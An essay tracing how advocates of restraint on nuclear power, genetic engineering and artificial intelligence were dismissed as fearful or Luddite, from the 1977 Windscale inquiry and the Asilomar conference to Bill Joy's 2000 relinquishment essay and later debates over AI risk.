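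DuPont also told Frontline that the activists "really aren't anti-nuclear" but "much more anti-technology", and opposed to big business and big government. Science for the People's *Prospects and Problems*, an activist's essay, gives this some support, arguing that the movement's main potential lay in raising its members' political consciousness. Yet *Generating post-modernity* (2021), a history of French and West German activists, finds that they looked forward as well as back when they questioned the usual story of progress.

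Levi and Holder (1986), in *Nuclear Power*, set out to test the phobia theory on 210 students, using a questionnaire about California's Diablo Canyon plant. Acceptance of nuclear power was lower among more environmentalist students and higher among those who believed experts' safety evaluations. These correlations don't establish what caused the students' opinions, but they suggest that trust in experts is worth studying alongside fear.

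In *Public Perceptions of Risk*, the sociologist Wynne (1983) treated trust as central to how people perceive risk. Psychologists usually compared the "objective" risk of a technology with the risk people perceived, then looked for what had distorted that perception. Wynne objected that this assumes people react only to the physical hazard, when they also react to the institutions that manage it. One of his examples was hospitals that used radioactive materials every day, where staff showed almost no interest in the public controversy over low doses of radiation. A plumber's concern was whether he could trust the technicians not to pour radioactive waste down the ordinary drains.

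Soviet officials used a related term, "radiophobia", or excessive fear of radiation, to explain illnesses that people blamed on fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. DuPont returned to the subject after the Fukushima accident in Japan, telling NPR's *Fear Dominates Discussions On Nuclear Power* (2011) that people in California were taking potassium iodide, a drug that protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine. The diagnosis is much more convincing in the California case because it concerns a specific behavior, an ocean away from the accident, that anyone could compare with measured doses.

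### The Windscale inquiry

In Britain, a judge had to assess both the fear and the arguments. British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL), a state-owned company, wanted to build a plant called THORP at Windscale, on the Cumbrian coast. It would reprocess spent reactor fuel from Britain and abroad, separating out the uranium and plutonium for further use. A public inquiry sat for 100 days between June and November 1977. Greenhalgh, a former director of the British Nuclear Forum, reports in *After Parker* that objectors called 84 witnesses and BNFL called 17.

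The objectors had many arguments besides the danger of radiation. They said that returning plutonium to foreign customers would help nuclear weapons spread, and that guarding it against terrorists would threaten civil liberties. They also said that nobody needed the plant yet, and that building it would pre-empt a decision on fast breeder reactors, which run on plutonium and can produce more of it than they consume. They doubted that the regulators were independent or competent. Friends of the Earth asked for a delay of at least ten years, mainly because of the weapons risk.

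Parker (1978), in *The Windscale Inquiry*, recommended that BNFL receive permission "without delay". The judge accepted that some anxieties had grounds but thought many came from "a fear of anything nuclear", partly because the public had first learned of nuclear energy from the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He also blamed a lack of reliable information, an early example of what scholars later called the deficit model.

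The inquiry was good at settling questions that measurement could answer. One objector suggested that lakes supplying Manchester's water contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Parker had samples taken, which showed that a person would need to drink at least 10,000 litres a day to reach the recommended limit. A person could safely eat up to 30 tonnes a day of potatoes grown in Isle of Man seaweed. He criticised a campaigner's film in which flames from a Sheffield coke works looked like the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. He also criticised officials for describing the most exposed people's radiation doses as generally "a small fraction" of the limit, when the heaviest eaters of local fish had received 34 per cent of it in 1975 and 44 per cent in 1976.

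Parker dealt less well with questions of value. Some objectors had called plutonium a "Faustian bargain", a comparison that the physicist Alvin Weinberg, a supporter of nuclear power, had popularised in 1972. Weinberg meant that society accepts a duty to watch over dangerous materials for a very long time in return for nuclear energy. Parker called the comparison "emotive nonsense", because a natural reactor in Gabon had made plutonium in the distant past. That discovery refutes one party's claim that plutonium is man-made, but it has no bearing on whether people should take on the duty.

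Parker handled trust in a similar way. The inquiry found that some people with duties under Windscale's emergency plan did not know it, and one local councillor had never heard of the committee meant to reassure residents. Parker was also not satisfied that the nuclear inspectors had as much expertise as the designers whose work they checked. He treated these as faults to correct and found the system adequate to control THORP's emissions. Someone who already distrusted the authorities could reasonably have seen the same faults as a reason to wait until they were fixed.

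*Rationality and Ritual*, Wynne's book on the inquiry, argues that the legal procedure was a ritual in which the authorities fixed the rules and scope of the debate beforehand, then presented a political choice as the result of finding facts. Wynne had taken part in the inquiry for an objectors' group, the Network for Nuclear Concern, so he wasn't a neutral observer. But Parker's report supports much of his case. Parker wrote that it was not for him to judge the morality of reprocessing, yet he recommended going ahead at once, which is hard to do without deciding how much weight the moral objections deserve.

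*Windscale Report*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called Parker's report a "nuclear apologia" and wrongly said that it did not discuss the objectors' cases. Parker listed 17 of their contentions and answered them at length. Seventeen of the objectors' witnesses complained to *The Times* that he had misunderstood, misrepresented, distorted or ignored their evidence.

Greenhalgh replied that an inquiry should establish facts and leave values to Parliament. That division is sensible, and Parliament did hold two debates. Hansard's *Windscale Special Development Order* records that in the second, an MP opposed to the plant pointed out that BNFL had said it could withstand a delay of up to five years without affecting the fast reactor programme. But another MP, Arthur Palmer, said the opponents had been "defeated on the facts". By then the factual findings were being used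 to answer objections that were not about facts. The Commons approved the plant on 15 May 1978 by 224 votes to 80.

Each side accused the other of being emotional. Patterson (1978), of Friends of the Earth, wrote to *The Spectator* that he found it difficult to understand BNFL's "emotional commitment" to a plant with no apparent economic justification. Later events partly support him. THORP opened in 1994, the year Britain closed its prototype fast reactor, and shut in 2018. In January 2025 the government decided to put its stock of separated civil plutonium into a solid form for disposal. Parker could not have known any of this, but the objectors had said that nobody was likely to need the plant.

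### Proposals that were heard

In the United States, opponents of nuclear power openly proposed restraint and sometimes won. In February 1976 three engineers, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned from General Electric's nuclear division and said publicly that they thought reactors were too dangerous. They campaigned for Proposition 15, which would have imposed severe conditions on nuclear plants in California. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* called the 8 June vote "a pivotal confrontation", and about two thirds of voters rejected the measure.

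Shortly before the vote, California's legislature passed a milder measure, a moratorium on new reactors until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. The condition was achievable, but the United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel. In 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld the law, although only the federal government may regulate radiation safety. The law survived because the state could defend it without mentioning fear. The court accepted that California had an economic purpose, since a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to close.

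In the same year, Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, led by the nuclear physicist Sir Brian Flowers, reached a similar position. It advised against a large nuclear programme until someone had shown beyond reasonable doubt that long-lived waste could be safely contained. In December 1977 the MP Leo Abse cited its warnings about terrorism in a Commons motion, printed in Hansard (1977), that opposed moving to a plutonium economy without protecting civil liberties. Yet Parker listed Flowers among people who favoured the continued growth of nuclear power. Flowers wanted nuclear power to expand, but not yet, so he was not opposed to technology as such.

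The largest campaign concerned weapons. In 1980 the arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Hundreds of thousands of people, by some estimates a million, marched in New York in June 1982. President Reagan questioned the campaign's loyalty, suggesting that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating its honest supporters, but voters in most of the states that held a referendum that year supported the freeze. The House of Representatives passed a resolution for it in 1983, but the Senate did not, and the freeze never happened.

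Technical credentials helped these speakers get a hearing. American citizen groups had struggled to find "a respectable technical basis" for their fear of reactor accidents, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019), which describes how the Union of Concerned Scientists intervened against the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. Nobody could plausibly claim that three General Electric engineers did not understand reactors. But their credentials protected them less against attacks on their motives. The three belonged to Creative Initiative, a Californian spiritual movement whose members campaigned for Proposition 15, so defenders of nuclear power could explain the resignations without discussing reactor safety. Credentials did not decide the outcome either. Parker called the witnesses who warned him about weapons "eminent people with wide knowledge" but rejected their conclusion.

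### The defenders' case today

The title of Beckmann's *The Health Hazards of NOT Going Nuclear* (1976) contains the best argument for nuclear power, which is that refusing a reactor usually means burning fuel instead. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, oil 18 and gas 3. Nuclear power causes about 0.03, close to wind and solar, even including Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year. At these rates, generating that much electricity from coal would cause nearly 200 deaths a year, compared with about one every four years from the reactor.

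The coal figure comes mainly from European studies of air pollution, and plants with better filters cause fewer deaths. Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll also vary, but adding several thousand more cancer deaths would still leave nuclear power far safer than coal. So where opposition to a reactor kept a coal plant running, people probably died as a result. This is a serious argument against many antinuclear campaigns, and much stronger than the phobia diagnosis. But it has little bearing on Windscale, because THORP generated no electricity, and deaths per terawatt-hour don't measure the chance that plutonium will end up in a bomb.

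Governments have been changing their minds about nuclear power. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 law to phase it out, and in June the World Bank ended its long refusal to finance it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had supported a 2016 agreement to close the Diablo Canyon plant, but in 2022 he pushed through a law to keep it open. Taiwan, however, shut its last reactor in May 2025. Most people who voted in a referendum that August favoured restarting it, but the measure failed because turnout was too low.

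Public fear seems to have weakened too. Physics World's *Nuclear fear revisited* reports that the historian Spencer Weart found a decline after 1986, which he linked partly to easing tension between the superpowers. If he is right, some of the fear of power stations was fear of the bomb, as both DuPont and Parker thought. But governments in the 2020s were also responding to climate change and insecure gas supplies, which mattered much less in 1976. Their new policies do not show that California was wrong to ask where the waste would go.

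The accusation of irrational fear did little to stop restraint in the United States. Utilities were already cancelling and deferring reactors before DuPont began his work. In 1977 they ordered two, cancelled four and deferred 26, according to *Out of the frying pan into the PWR* (1978), an article critical of nuclear power. By the end of that year a large plant cost $900 million, four times as much as in 1972. The *New York Review of Books* attributed the increase to correcting design defects and adding safety systems in response to public concern. DuPont himself complained that fear had made nuclear power unaffordable.

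Britain built THORP, but the government and the main opposition party both supported it and would probably have done so whatever anyone called the objectors. The pressure to sound rational may have affected how opponents argued more than it affected the decision. Grove-White, a British environmental campaigner, recalled that alternatives to official plans could persuade only if campaigners framed them in terms of the kind of knowledge the institutions used. At Windscale, that meant a witness with a dose estimate was more likely to persuade than one who thought the bargain was wrong.

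## Genetic engineering: objections treated as ignorance of science

The best-known call for restraint in genetic engineering came from the scientists who had developed the technique. In June 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to raise a concern about an experiment Berg was planning. Berg wanted to put DNA from SV40, a virus that made hamster cells grow uncontrollably, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Berg dismissed the concern, then discussed it with colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later.

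Three years later, Berg chaired a committee that asked scientists throughout the world to postpone experiments too. The committee's letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), listed two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA from different organisms joined in a laboratory. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The halt was to last until researchers had assessed the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

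The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had devised the method. The proposal was precautionary, and the signatories conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that waiting might mean abandoning worthwhile experiments. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

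### What Asilomar settled and what it left out

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead under precautions matched to its estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. Riskier experiments also required bacteria that could barely multiply outside a laboratory.

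A few experiments stayed on hold, including copying toxin genes and DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The participants wanted strict standards at the start, to be revised as they learned more. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned many of these principles into rules in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as experience accumulated, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The moratorium therefore had a condition that people could meet, and they used the time to meet it. Even so, James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure and had signed the 1974 letter, later called the halt "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine.

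The organisers kept some large questions off the agenda. David Baltimore told the opening session that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, then said the meeting was not designed to address that. One working group wanted a treaty against altering microbes for any military purpose, but the organisers left its statement out of their draft. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had already begun a programme to make weapons by altering microbes. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, said the meeting also excluded human genetic intervention, and so dealt with "the means, not the ends".

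Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent a document to the Asilomar conference but did not send anyone to defend it. One member, the MIT biologist Jonathan King, said it would have been "a set-up" to have one left-winger among 150 people. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, thought most participants read the document and threw it away.

Narrowing the agenda probably made agreement possible, because biologists can find out whether a weakened bacterium survives outside the laboratory but have no special authority over whether anyone should redesign human beings. The narrower agenda also made people who later raised the wider questions seem to be reopening something the experts had settled.

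### The Cambridge hearings

Outsiders joined the debate in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a newspaper and called a hearing for 23 June 1976. In a recording included in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he asks the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, because most people in the room are laypeople. *From Controversy to Cure*, a journalist's account, also quotes him asking whether scientists ever exercised poor judgment and whether they ever had accidents.

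People can ask that without knowing any genetics, and some who knew a great deal about it had similar worries. According to GBH News (2026), King testified that he would not trust his health to safety officials who publicly said there was "absolutely no danger".

Nine days later Berg (1976) wrote to the council, asking what "self-appointed vigilante groups" would condemn next "on the pretext of imagined risk" and urging the councillors to choose partnership over a "conspiracy of repression". Two years earlier he had asked the world's biologists to stop work because of a risk that nobody had demonstrated. He had reasons for changing his mind. The NIH rules now existed, and he argued that the special laboratories and weakened bacteria together made an effective barrier. In his view the condition had been met. The critics disputed this, and he could have answered them without calling them vigilantes.

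Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported that Watson called the critics "kooks", "shits" and "incompetents". Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, said that people who worried about infection were totally ignorant of medicine's long record of handling dangerous germs safely. He said those who feared a runaway microbe were "either hysterics" or trying to wreck a field of research. Yet the critics included George Wald, a Nobel laureate, and Robert Sinsheimer, the head of biology at Caltech. Davis made a stronger argument when he discussed how hard it is for a microbe to become dangerous. The chemist John Abelson said that five years of work had produced no reported infection.

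Vellucci hoped for a two-year halt. Science for the People reported that the council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt, covering only experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment. The council later extended it by three months. It also appointed a board of residents, including a physician, a nun who worked as a nurse, and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company. None had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would.

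The board unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH rules with some additions. The council agreed in February 1977. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that Vellucci's amendment for a complete ban failed. The ordinance, the first American law on recombinant DNA, extended the NIH rules to privately funded work and banned the most dangerous class of experiment in the city.

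Cambridge then became a world centre of biotechnology. Phillip Sharp, a Nobel laureate who co-founded the drug company Biogen, told GBH News that the settled rules "took away a lot of uncertainty" and made the city a perfect place to locate the company. David Clem, a former councillor who made money developing property for the industry, says much the same. Harvard and MIT might have attracted the companies anyway, so the rules may have mattered less than these men suggest. But six months of restraint did not ruin the field, though Berg's letter might have led the council to fear it would.

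### Jeremy Rifkin

Jeremy Rifkin, a former campus radical who began writing against genetic engineering in 1977, was the critic most often called a Luddite. He had no scientific training. Stephen Jay Gould, the Harvard palaeontologist, described Rifkin's 1983 book *Algeny* as "a cleverly constructed tract of anti-intellectual propaganda masquerading as scholarship". *Jeremy Rifkin*, an online notebook entry hostile to Rifkin, describes the review as more effective because Gould was himself worried about careless and greedy uses of biology. Gould objected to how Rifkin handled evidence and ideas, which does not imply that genetic engineering should go unregulated.

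The press reported cruder attacks. Time's *The Most Hated Man In Science* reported that many scientists saw Rifkin as a Luddite with "skewed science and misplaced mystical zeal". The geneticist Norton Zinder, another signatory of the 1974 letter, called him a "fool" and a "demagogue". A piece in the Los Angeles Times (1986) said of his credentials that "he has none". The Seattle Times' *'Beyond Beef'* (1993) reported that critics compared his lawsuits to machine breaking. That comparison is poor because machine breakers, unlike Rifkin, were not asking a judge to apply the law.

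Rifkin's main demand, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Biotechnology's gadfly*, was a halt to gene-splicing until someone had developed a "science of risk assessment" and settled who would insure against the damage. He told the trade publication BioWorld that he was not a Luddite and supported genetic engineering in some circumstances. But his organisation, the Foundation on Economic Trends, filed about six lawsuits a year, and according to Time he fought surrogate motherhood, the patenting of animals and the launch of a spacecraft carrying plutonium. Objecting to so many things gave others some reason to discount any one of his warnings.

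A court, however, has to decide whether the particular complaint is right. In 1983 the NIH approved a University of California plan to spray crops with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. Rifkin sued under the law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. In the opinion, reproduced in vLex's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, the judge noted that all the parties agreed there had been no environmental impact statement or assessment, so Rifkin's understanding of genetics hardly mattered. In May 1984 the judge blocked the test and NIH approval of similar ones.

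The appeals court lifted the wider ban in February 1985 but kept the test on hold, finding that the NIH had not adequately considered whether the test needed a full environmental study (ELR, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, 1985). Researchers sprayed such bacteria in California in 1987. Rifkin lost other cases, including a challenge to the government's new framework for regulating biotechnology, which a judge dismissed in December 1986 (Byrne, *Suits on Biotech Rules Dismissed*).

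The Luddite label lowered Rifkin's standing among scientists, but it did not stop him from winning when he had a good legal point. Time called him "surely justified" in seeking precise regulation, though it questioned whether his own attacks on scientists as mad magicians were fair. His strongest argument was that the NIH had neglected a procedural duty, which people could accept without sharing his view of nature.

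### Modified crops and the deficit model

In Europe, shoppers as well as activists resisted genetically modified (GM) products. The European Union authorised no new GM products after April 1998, and in June 1999 its environment ministers established a de facto moratorium. Many officials and scientists explained the resistance with what sociologists call the deficit model, which assumes that people oppose a technology because they do not understand the science, and implies that the remedy is to teach them.

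Many Europeans knew little about genetics. In surveys of the period, only about a third knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes. *Historical Examples of Opposition to Technological Progress*, a forum post, attributes most of the opposition in the 1990s to misinformation, and reports that 88 percent of members of a large American scientific society considered GM food safe to eat. These figures show that the public and scientists differed, but not that ignorance caused the opposition, since people who know little about genes may have other reasons to object.

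A European Commission project known as PABE looked for those reasons. Its report, *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001), draws on 55 focus groups, eleven each in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The researchers recruited groups they expected to disagree with one another. They also interviewed people with a stake in the dispute, observed meetings and read documents to compare what the public thought with what officials, companies and campaigners believed it thought.

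The participants knew little about the technique, but most of their concerns did not depend on mistakes about it. They asked why anyone needed these crops, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them, and who would pay if something went wrong. They drew on their knowledge that bees fly from field to field, that people do not always follow rules, and that institutions had handled earlier dangers badly. They saw the handling of BSE, the cattle disease that had spread to people through beef, as typical of official behaviour.

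Few of them were simply for or against GM crops, and they did not demand zero risk. They took it for granted that science could not foresee everything, and officials' denial of uncertainty made them distrustful. They judged medical uses more favourably, partly because they thought medicines were better tested and regulated. They also admired the aim of helping farmers in poor countries, but considered the slogan that GM crops could "feed the world" manipulative marketing.

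Focus groups can show how people reason, but they are a poor measure of how many reason that way. The reasons people give in a discussion may also differ from those that guide their purchases. And Wynne, who directed the project, had been criticising attempts to explain public opinion by ignorance since his work on Windscale. But a much larger survey fits the main finding. *Biotechnology and the European public*, which analysed polling from November 1999, found widespread opposition to GM food alongside continued support for medical and environmental uses. General ignorance of genetics cannot easily explain why the same people accepted one use and rejected another.

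The deficit model has some merit. The Cambridge board knew no molecular biology, spent four months learning about it, and then backed the research. But its members also asked for extra safeguards, and they had learned the scientists' answers about safety procedures, which an information campaign explaining only how genes work would have left out.

### Golden Rice and the cost of saying no

ITIF nominated a campaign against engineered salmon for its Luddite Awards, but opponents of GM crops have faced a far more serious accusation, that their opposition causes deaths. Golden Rice, announced by its inventors in 2000, is engineered to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of the vitamin blinds and kills children in countries where many families eat little besides rice.

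In June 2016, more than 100 Nobel laureates signed an open letter asking Greenpeace to end its campaign against GM crops, particularly Golden Rice. They cited estimates that vitamin A deficiency affected 250 million people and caused one to two million preventable deaths a year. "Opposition based on emotion and dogma contradicted by data must be stopped," they wrote, and they asked how many poor people had to die before the world considered this a crime against humanity.

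The scientific part of their case is strong. In the same year, the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that eating GM crops was riskier than eating conventional ones. Klümper and Qaim, two agricultural economists who pooled 147 studies in 2014, found that GM crops had on average raised yields by 22 percent and cut chemical pesticide use by 37 percent, with larger gains in developing countries. Refusing GM crops therefore means giving up benefits, and the loss often falls on people who did not make that choice.

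In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay in introducing Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years in India alone over the previous decade. A life year is one year of healthy life, so a child who dies young loses several dozen. If the estimate is even roughly right, the delay did enormous harm, and a vague possibility that the crop was dangerous would not justify it.

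It is harder to establish how much of that delay the opponents caused. Greenpeace denied blocking the rice and said the crop had failed to work as promised. The International Rice Research Institute, which was developing it, acknowledged in 2014 that its test lines yielded less on average than comparable local varieties. Farmers would not have wanted those lines even if Greenpeace had not opposed them. But protesters destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013, and the strict rules that campaigners had demanded made the breeding slower and more expensive.

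The campaigners' responsibility is clearer in later events. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for commercial growing in 2021, but in April 2024 an appeals court revoked the permit at the request of Greenpeace and a farmers' network, citing the lack of scientific certainty about the rice's safety. By then regulators had examined the rice, and children could have been eating it. A demand for certainty is close to impossible to meet, so the laureates' charge of dogma has some force here. The charge is much weaker against the people in the focus groups, who wanted monitoring, labels and somebody to hold responsible.

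### Cloning and the "bio-Luddites"

Education does even less to resolve moral disputes. After scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, almost everyone in American politics opposed cloning a baby. They disagreed about cloning human embryos to obtain stem cells. These cells might one day repair damaged tissue, but researchers could get them only by destroying the embryo.

In July 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, unanimously opposed cloning to produce children. It also voted ten to seven to recommend a four-year moratorium on cloning for research, which the minority preferred to allow under regulation. Forty Nobel laureates had opposed a ban that spring, arguing that it would hold back work on serious diseases.

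Supporters of human enhancement coined their own names for their opponents. The sociologist James Hughes wrote of "bioLuddites" in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the milder "bioconservatives", among whom he included Rifkin and two members of the council, Francis Fukuyama and its chairman, Leon Kass. Bostrom's term is more accurate because it describes a position on biology without implying that the people who hold it are ignorant or hate machines. Kass had trained as a physician and a biochemist, and more knowledge of embryos would not have settled the question of what people owe to them.

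Congress enacted neither recommendation. Nobody derived stem cells from a cloned human embryo until 2013, long after a four-year moratorium would have expired, so in hindsight the moratorium would probably have done patients little harm. But the council could not have known that, and a moratorium might also have delayed the 2013 result.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use almost only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Because immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, the scientists feared that such a bacterium could infect people, animals and plants while escaping their defences. Few natural predators could digest it, so it might also spread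 unchecked.

The signatories included Kate Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria or fund such work unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. Their recommendation is closer to relinquishment than to the pause of 1974, because they set no date or programme for resuming the work.

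By 2026 the discussion had moved to how governments might enforce such a limit. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reported that scientists were pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), written for the think tank RAND, estimated that mirror life was perhaps ten to 30 years away. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), the synthetic biologist John Glass said that "pretty much everyone" agreed mirror life should not be created, but Ireland found that preventing it was proving difficult.

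As in 1974, the people asking for restraint were among those best able to do the work, a standing that Rifkin and Vellucci lacked. But agreeing to restraint on mirror bacteria also meant giving up much less. Biologists in 1974 postponed experiments they were about to carry out, and opponents of Golden Rice were obstructing a crop meant for malnourished children. Mirror bacteria are at least a decade away, no company sells them, and chemists can make many useful mirror molecules, including possible drugs, without a living cell. Experts issued this warning and heeding it meant giving up little, so the support for it is not evidence of which factor mattered more.

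Banning more kinds of research means giving up more of its benefits. A mirror ribosome, a version of the structure that assembles proteins in cells, could make mirror drugs much more cheaply, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror bacterium. Scientists who agree that no one should make the bacterium still disagree about whether to stop work on the ribosome.

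## Artificial intelligence: warnings treated as opposition to progress

Bill Joy had written widely used software and co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, where he was chief scientist. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000, he argued that people should give up the most dangerous parts of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics before anyone had built them (Joy, 2000). This would have ruled out far more than mirror bacteria. By robotics he meant intelligent machines, so his essay was an early and widely read proposal to restrain what people now call AI.

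### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy worried mainly about self-replication. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, but an engineered microbe, a molecule-sized machine or a robot could make copies of itself. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but he thought knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies, so a small group could do damage that had once taken a state. He expected computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030.

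Joy considered two other ways to avoid the danger. One was a defensive shield, such as the artificial immune system that the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed for the biosphere, but Joy feared that it might attack the biosphere itself. The other was moving into space, which would leave most people behind. That left relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by treaties banning biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder for technologies that companies were developing for profit. The model is also weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and continued altering microbes for weapons.

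Joy had come to the subject through a passage quoted in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It describes people growing so dependent on machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Readers learn only on the next page that Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy wrote that Kaczynski "is clearly a Luddite, but simply saying this does not dismiss his argument". Joy began showing friends the passage and watching their reactions when they learned who had written it.

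Joy also objected to the label in a less extreme case. The *New York Times* had promised, in a headline, rice with built-in vitamin A "Unless the Luddites win". Joy asked whether his friends Amory and Hunter Lovins, who had just published a critique of engineered crops, were Luddites, and answered "Certainly not." He believed they would agree that Golden Rice was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care.

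Some replies to Joy were the kind he had objected to. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) reported that "sensationalists", or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had pounced on the Kaczynski quotation. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier thinking on future technologies. The novelist Robert Sawyer had agreed with Joy about the dangers of AI, yet in *Bill Joy, 15 years on* (2015) he still called the essay an "antitechnology manifesto". Joy had written in the essay that the Industrial Revolution had immeasurably improved everyone's life.

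Brown and Duguid (2000), two researchers connected with Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, gave a better answer in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They began by calling Joy "No luddite" and "an awe-inspiring technologist", but thought he had tunnel vision, seeing the technology but not the society around it. In the 1950s futurists had predicted a small reactor in every home. Protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties had since slowed the growth of nuclear power almost to a halt, and consumer boycotts were doing the same to engineered crops. They also argued that Joy had treated enormous steps as small ones, such as the step from simulating a molecular machine to losing control of a real one.

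Brown and Duguid's forecast of what machines could learn to do has aged badly. They thought computer science was about as far as ever from matching the linguistic competence of a five-year-old. Their argument that protesters and regulators keep technology under control has held up better, but it depends on people who, like Joy, push for restraint, and those people are the most likely to be called Luddites. Brown and Duguid used the word that way themselves, writing that "pessimists and luddites" had foreseen a nuclear apocalypse. They did see part of this problem. They wrote that warnings can prevent the future they predict, and they ended by thanking Joy for his.

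Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and often defended him against people who thought such machines impossible. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) rejected giving up whole fields. He argued that millions of people with cancer would lose possible treatments and that any country that stopped would be committing "economic suicide". He said the work would continue underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it. He also thought no one could stop nanotechnology as such, because it was the result of countless separate projects to make things smaller.

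Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute against building machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Another was a design in which self-copying machines had to get their copying instructions from a secure central server. Joy had never specified which research should stop, so Kurzweil could fairly ask how much Joy meant to give up. The two might well have agreed on the Foresight rule.

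Kurzweil also quoted Kaczynski, but for nearly the opposite purpose. Kaczynski had argued that modern technology is a single system, so nobody can discard the bad parts and keep the good. Kurzweil thought this was largely right and took it as a reason not to abandon whole fields. He too judged the argument separately from the man who made it.

### A catalogue of dismissals

Few people followed up on Joy's proposal. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the researcher Matthijs Maas, noted that plans to contain advanced AI altogether had received little attention, often because people assumed that competitors would go ahead regardless. Researchers did warn about AI, but others dismissed their warnings. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected these dismissals. He works on AI safety and declared his bias.

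His list of epithets includes "alarmism", "technopanic", "paranoid", "crypto-religious" and "AI weenies". It also includes "Luddite", but his only source for that word is ITIF's award for 2015. Most of the other words imply that the person giving the warning is a fantasist. A few are taken out of context. "Terminator-like fantasies" comes from Brown and Duguid's reply, in which they praised Joy as a technologist and asked people to listen to him.

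The catalogue is more useful as a list of arguments. It lists 35 objections in six groups, and most have nothing to do with anyone's character. Some people argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, is impossible or centuries away. Others say that operators could switch off a dangerous system, or that machines will seek power only if someone programs them to. One objection is about credentials, on the grounds that safety researchers don't write code. Yampolskiy answers that people can understand the danger of biological weapons without having worked in a laboratory.

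He also called his more extreme opponents "AI risk deniers", compared them with people who deny climate change, and suggested that researchers whose salaries and stock options depend on AI cannot judge it impartially. His remedy was education. He wrote that it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. This is the deficit model again, now applied to people who wanted the technology to go ahead, though a well-informed researcher could read the same literature and still think the danger small.

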